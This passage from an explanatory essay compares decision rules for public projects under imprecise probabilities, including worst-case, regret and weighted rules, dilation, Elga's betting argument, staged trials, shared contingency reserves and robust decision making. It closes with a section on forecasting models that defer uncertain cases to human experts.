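The range rules out doing nothing, because the pilot has a higher expected value at every probability in it. But the full build is better than the pilot only if the chance of failure is below about 38%. The committee members therefore disagree, and the ministry needs a rule for choosing between the pilot and the full build.

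### Full build or pilot?

The best-known rule comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Under this worst-case rule, people choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The pilot's lowest expected value is 12.5 and the full build's is −10, so the ministry runs the pilot. If it instead uses the midpoint of the range, 35%, it chooses the full build, which then has an expected value of 23, compared with 17.75 for the pilot.

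A third rule compares regrets, meaning how far each option's expected value falls short of the best option's at a given probability. At 20%, the pilot's expected value is 33 lower than the full build's. At 50%, the full build's is 22.5 lower than the pilot's. A ministry that wants to minimize its largest regret therefore chooses the full build.

The midpoint rule is unjustified in this example. The ends of the range come from two extreme assumptions about how the threats are related, so there is no reason to single out the middle. If the threats are independent, the chance of failure is 42% and the pilot is the better choice.

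Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their rule from postulates about preferences, as Savage derived his. They weaken the requirement that a preference between two options must survive mixing both with any third option, applying it only when the third option pays the same whatever happens. They also assume an aversion to uncertainty. Someone indifferent between betting on black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn should be at least as happy to let a coin decide the color, because the coin gives her exactly a one-in-three chance of winning. They prove that anyone who satisfies their postulates chooses as though she had a set of probabilities and ranked options by their worst expected value. But because the set is derived from her choices, it need not match her evidence.

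In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Manski (2025) prefers the regret rule because a decision whose largest possible regret is small is close to the best one whatever the truth is. Under the worst-case rule, only how bad the outcome could be matters, even if every other option would have been just as bad.

One weakness of the regret rule is that an option nobody chooses can affect the decision. Suppose the ministry could also back a rival design that gains $80 million if the payments system would have failed and loses $20 million otherwise. Its expected value is $0 at a 20% chance of failure and $30 million at 50%. Adding this option raises the full build's largest regret to $40 million and leaves the pilot's at $33 million, so the ministry switches from the full build to the pilot.

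The answer also depends on how the ministry measures regret. If it compares final outcomes instead of expected values, regret could reach 70 for the pilot (if the system works) and 120 for the full build (if it fails). The ministry would then choose the pilot, and the evidence for a range of 20% to 50% would not affect its decision.

Manski shows that a planner who minimizes the largest regret will often diversify. If the ministry could make the same choice separately in 100 similar regions, it would do the full build in 60 and run pilots in 40. Its largest regret per region would fall from 22.5 to 13.5.

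When a project is single and indivisible, as a payments system may be, officials can diversify only by choosing at random, and few would want to tell parliament they had done so. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study choices between a new policy and the status quo when even unlimited data might not reveal which is better. If the data leave enough uncertainty about this, infinitely many decision rules minimize the largest regret, and all of them sometimes choose at random.

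### Is the worst-case rule too cautious?

The worst-case rule depends heavily on where the range ends. If the ministry lowered the top of the range from 50% to 37%, it would choose the full build. The top is often the least well-supported part of a range, since it is the highest probability that nobody has ruled out. The other two rules have a similar problem, since a ministry following either one would switch to the pilot if it raised the bottom of the range from 20% to 26%.

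Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a more serious result for problems such as predicting a policy's effect at home from trials in other countries. As long as the policy could be harmful, the worst-case rule keeps the status quo whatever the trials show, because any rule that sometimes adopts the policy does worse in the harmful case than never adopting it. A policymaker can avoid this by first using the trials to narrow the range of possibilities and then applying the worst-case rule to those that remain, but she must then decide which ones the trials have ruled out.

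In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the worst-case rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He makes exceptions where the worst cases are fairly likely, or so bad that they are worth preventing even if they are very unlikely. In those two situations, comparing expected costs and benefits may already justify prevention, so the rule adds little. His other exceptions are fat tails and Knightian uncertainty. Even then, he sees a problem if preventing the worst case is very expensive or means giving up large gains. A new technology may offer what he calls "miracles", and a regulator who looks only at the worst case gives them no weight.

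Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, also finds the rule a blunt tool, but he thinks that agencies need some formal method so that they do not neglect catastrophes they cannot quantify. He favors a weighted average of the worst and best expected values:

α × (lower expected value) + (1 − α) × (upper expected value).

An official has to decide which worst and best cases are plausible enough to consider and how pessimistically to weigh them. If she sets α at 0.5, the full build scores 23 and the pilot 17.75. The pilot scores higher once α rises above about 0.59.

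Farber values the method's openness, since politicians and the public can see the official's choice of α and argue about it. But for this project, choosing α has the same effect as choosing a probability. An α of 0.5 is the midpoint rule, and an α of 0.59 corresponds to a 38% chance of failure. Stating α is still more honest than forecasting 38%, because the official presents the number as her degree of caution, not as a fact about the project.

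### When a test makes the range wider

New evidence can also widen a range of probabilities, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose half of the servers from a factory are faulty, and the ministry can test one. The test is equally reliable for faulty and sound servers, but its reliability could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Before the test, the chance that the server is faulty is exactly 50%. If the result is "faulty", the chance equals the test's reliability, so the range is 30% to 90%. If the result is "sound", the range is 10% to 70%.

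The official knows before the test that any result will widen her range. Statisticians call this dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) explains that dilation is unsettling because people expect at least some possible results to sharpen their judgment.

Dilation can lead to bad decisions. A ticket that pays $100 if the server is faulty is worth exactly $50 before the test. Afterwards its lower expected value is $30 or $10, depending on the result. Someone who reapplies the worst-case rule after each piece of evidence would therefore pay to avoid a free test. Someone with a single probability would never pay to avoid it, because free information cannot lower the expected value of her best decision.

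Defenders of imprecise probability reply that each committee member responds sensibly to the result. The members disagree because a test that is right less than half the time is evidence for the opposite of its result. The official can also decide before the test to keep the ticket whatever the result, and that plan is worth exactly $50 at every level of reliability. The reply is convincing up to a point, but it means she must sometimes choose a plan in advance and stick to it.

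A range of probabilities can also fail to narrow, no matter how much evidence arrives, if it includes every possible starting opinion, however firmly held. One remedy is to leave out the opinions that are held too firmly. Suppose the starting opinions about a hospital computer project's chance of cancellation run from 0 to 100%, but each has only the weight of ten past projects. After 30 cancellations in 120 projects, the range is 23% to 31%.

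### Refusing a certain $5

The philosopher Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person assigns a single probability to every claim. He imagines someone whose probability range for a claim, such as that a project will fail, is 10% to 80%. A bookmaker tells her he will offer two bets, one right after the other.

| Bet | Project fails | Project succeeds | Expected value over the range |
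|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loses $10 | Wins $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| B | Wins $15 | Loses $10 | −$7.50 to $10 |

Anyone who accepts both bets is certain to win $5. Someone who follows the worst-case rule refuses both, because the lowest expected value of each bet is negative. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one, since bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%.

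Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. Under the midpoint rule, she would accept both bets, but she would also value a $100 ticket on the project's failure at exactly $45. If her evidence is too vague to support a probability of 45%, Elga sees no reason for it to support a price of $45. She could instead refuse bet A and plan to accept bet B. Elga replies that if she cares only about money, refusing bet A doesn't change what bet B will now pay, so that refusal can't require her to accept bet B.

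In 2014, Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, replied that at least one rule for sets of probabilities forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele defend rules that permit refusing both, and point out that the stricter rule gives counterintuitive results in other problems.

A ministry can avoid the mistake more simply by evaluating the two bets as a package, which pays $5 whatever the probability. The danger is that organizations often judge proposals one at a time. One department might reject a project that pays only if oil is expensive, and another might reject one that pays only if oil is cheap, although the two together would be profitable at any price. Elga's example is therefore a better reason to compare whole sets of decisions than to invent a single probability.

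### Knight's own methods

In the chapter where he defines risk and uncertainty, Knight lists ways to deal with uncertainty. People can group cases, leave uncertainty to those better able to bear it (which he calls specialization), gain more control over the future, improve their predictions, spread losses, and choose less uncertain lines of business. Modern project management methods use all of these, though there is little good evidence of how much they improve results.

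Fixed-price contracts are an example of specialization. A contractor that has built 20 payments systems can probably judge the danger of an overrun better than a ministry building its first, and will bear it for a fee. But if the overrun is larger than the contractor can afford, the contractor goes bankrupt and the ministry is left with an unfinished system.

Staged commitment gives a ministry more control and better information. Suppose it can run a $5 million trial before it commits to the full build. The trial catches half of the systems that would fail and never rejects a good one. Because of the trial and the delay, going ahead gains $90 million if the system works and loses $130 million if it fails. The expected value is

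90(1 − *p*) − *p*(½ × 5 + ½ × 130) = 90 − 157.5*p*,

which is 58.5 at a 20% chance of failure and 11.25 at 50%. This is better than the full build throughout the range, and never more than 1.25 below the best option. The ministry no longer has to know whether the chance is above or below 38%.

These benefits depend on the ministry's willingness to stop. If it goes ahead even after a failed trial, the expected value is 90 − 220*p*, 10 lower than without the trial. Sponsors who understated the cost to win approval are unlikely to welcome a result that would end the project.

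A right to cancel can also cost more than it seems. Duke and Sunstein (2020), in *Freerolls and binds*, use the poker term "freeroll" for an option that might gain something and cannot lose anything. They warn against false freerolls, which have downsides that are hard to see. A clause that lets the ministry cancel after a trial may be a false freeroll, because the contractor will probably raise the price in return.

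### Parts that fail separately, designs that repeat

Modular design limits how far one failure can spread. In the simulated IT system discussed earlier, a faulty component that nothing else depended on raised the project's cost by 33%, while the same fault in a component with 75 dependents raised it to 26 times the budget. A ministry that keeps billing separate from the customer database may prevent a fault in one from spreading to the other, without predicting which will fail. The simulation illustrates the idea but is not evidence from real projects.

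Some evidence from real projects suggests that repeating a design helps. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compared 203 space missions by NASA, which mostly designed each one separately, and SpaceX, which built on a repeatable platform. It found that SpaceX's approach was ten times cheaper, twice as fast, and almost eliminated cost overruns.

Those are large differences, but the two organizations also differ in their goals, management and funding. A probe that carries new instruments to another planet is harder to standardize than a rocket that repeatedly launches satellites. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison how much of the saving came from the platform. The finding is still plausible, because rockets become much more reliable after their first few launches.

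Repetition also produces the group of similar cases that Knight thought was needed to measure a probability. After 50 launches of the same rocket design, its owner has a useful failure rate. But a hidden flaw in the design affects every copy.

### One reserve for a hundred projects

Projects can hold less money in reserve if they share a contingency fund. Suppose a government has 100 independent projects, each with a 20% chance of overrunning by $5 million. If each project keeps enough to cover its own overrun, the reserves total $500 million. The expected total overrun is $100 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so a shared reserve of $140 million would be enough about 98% of the time.

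If the chance of an overrun is between 20% and 50%, the government needs a larger reserve. At 50%, the expected total of overruns is $250 million and the standard deviation is $25 million, so the government needs about $300 million for similar protection. This shared reserve covers the whole range for about $200 million less than separate reserves for each project, even though the government still doesn't know the true rate.

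A shared fund also spreads losses. Knight thought it better for 100 people to lose $1,000 each than for one person to lose $100,000. But if overruns have a fat tail, a single project can exhaust the fund. A $10 million IT project that costs 20 times its budget would overspend by $190 million, which is more than the entire $140 million reserve.

### Testing a plan in a thousand futures

Researchers at the American institute RAND developed robust decision making, a way to look for plans that do reasonably well under many different assumptions. Farber describes it as a cycle. Analysts run a computer model of a plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, then search the results for the conditions in which the plan does badly. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.

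For the payments system, analysts might vary the number of users, the turnover of programmers, the date of the next change in the law and the contractor's finances. Suppose the plan fails in 300 of 1,000 simulated futures, and in most of these the law changes during the last year of construction. The ministry could then move the benefit rules into a separate module that programmers can replace quickly. If the revised plan still failed in 120 futures, the analysts would look for what those had in common.

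The analysts chose the futures and have no basis for treating them as equally likely, so the 300 failures do not mean that the plan has a 30% chance of failing. If they had included more futures with a late change in the law, the count would have been higher. The method is useful because it finds weaknesses that the ministry can fix. It cannot find a weakness that the model leaves out, so it offers little protection against radical uncertainty. The ministry must also judge how much to pay for protection against a future whose probability nobody knows.

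### Models that pass the case to a person

A forecasting model can also withhold a forecast when it is likely to be wrong, which computer scientists call selective prediction. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the trade-off between the model's coverage (the share of cases it forecasts) and its average error on those cases. A model that forecasts only the easiest cases will make few errors but leave most cases for people to judge.

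Under Chow's rule, a model gives a forecast only if its chance of error is below a threshold that depends on the costs. Suppose a wrong forecast costs a ministry $1 million and an expert review costs $100,000. If the expert were always right, the model should send her every case in which its chance of error is above 10%. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also accounts for the expert's errors. If she is wrong 5% of the time, a review costs $150,000 on average once her errors are included, and the threshold rises to 15%.

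Declining to answer the hard cases does not always improve the result. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that the share of cases a model declines does not measure what happens to them afterwards. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 21 wrong. It would have gotten 60 of the other 300 wrong, but the experts who receive them get 75 wrong. Deferring to the experts therefore raises total errors from 81 to 96.

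Chow's rule also requires a sound estimate of the model's chance of error, which is hardest to get for unfamiliar projects. A model that misclassifies a fusion plant as an ordinary power station will assign high confidence to its forecast, so the ministry needs a separate check for projects unlike those in the training data.

The expert who receives such a case has no record of fusion plants either, so her probability may be no better. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) mentions collecting more data as another option when a model abstains. For a fusion plant, the expert may help most by recommending a test of the least proven component before the ministry pays for the rest.
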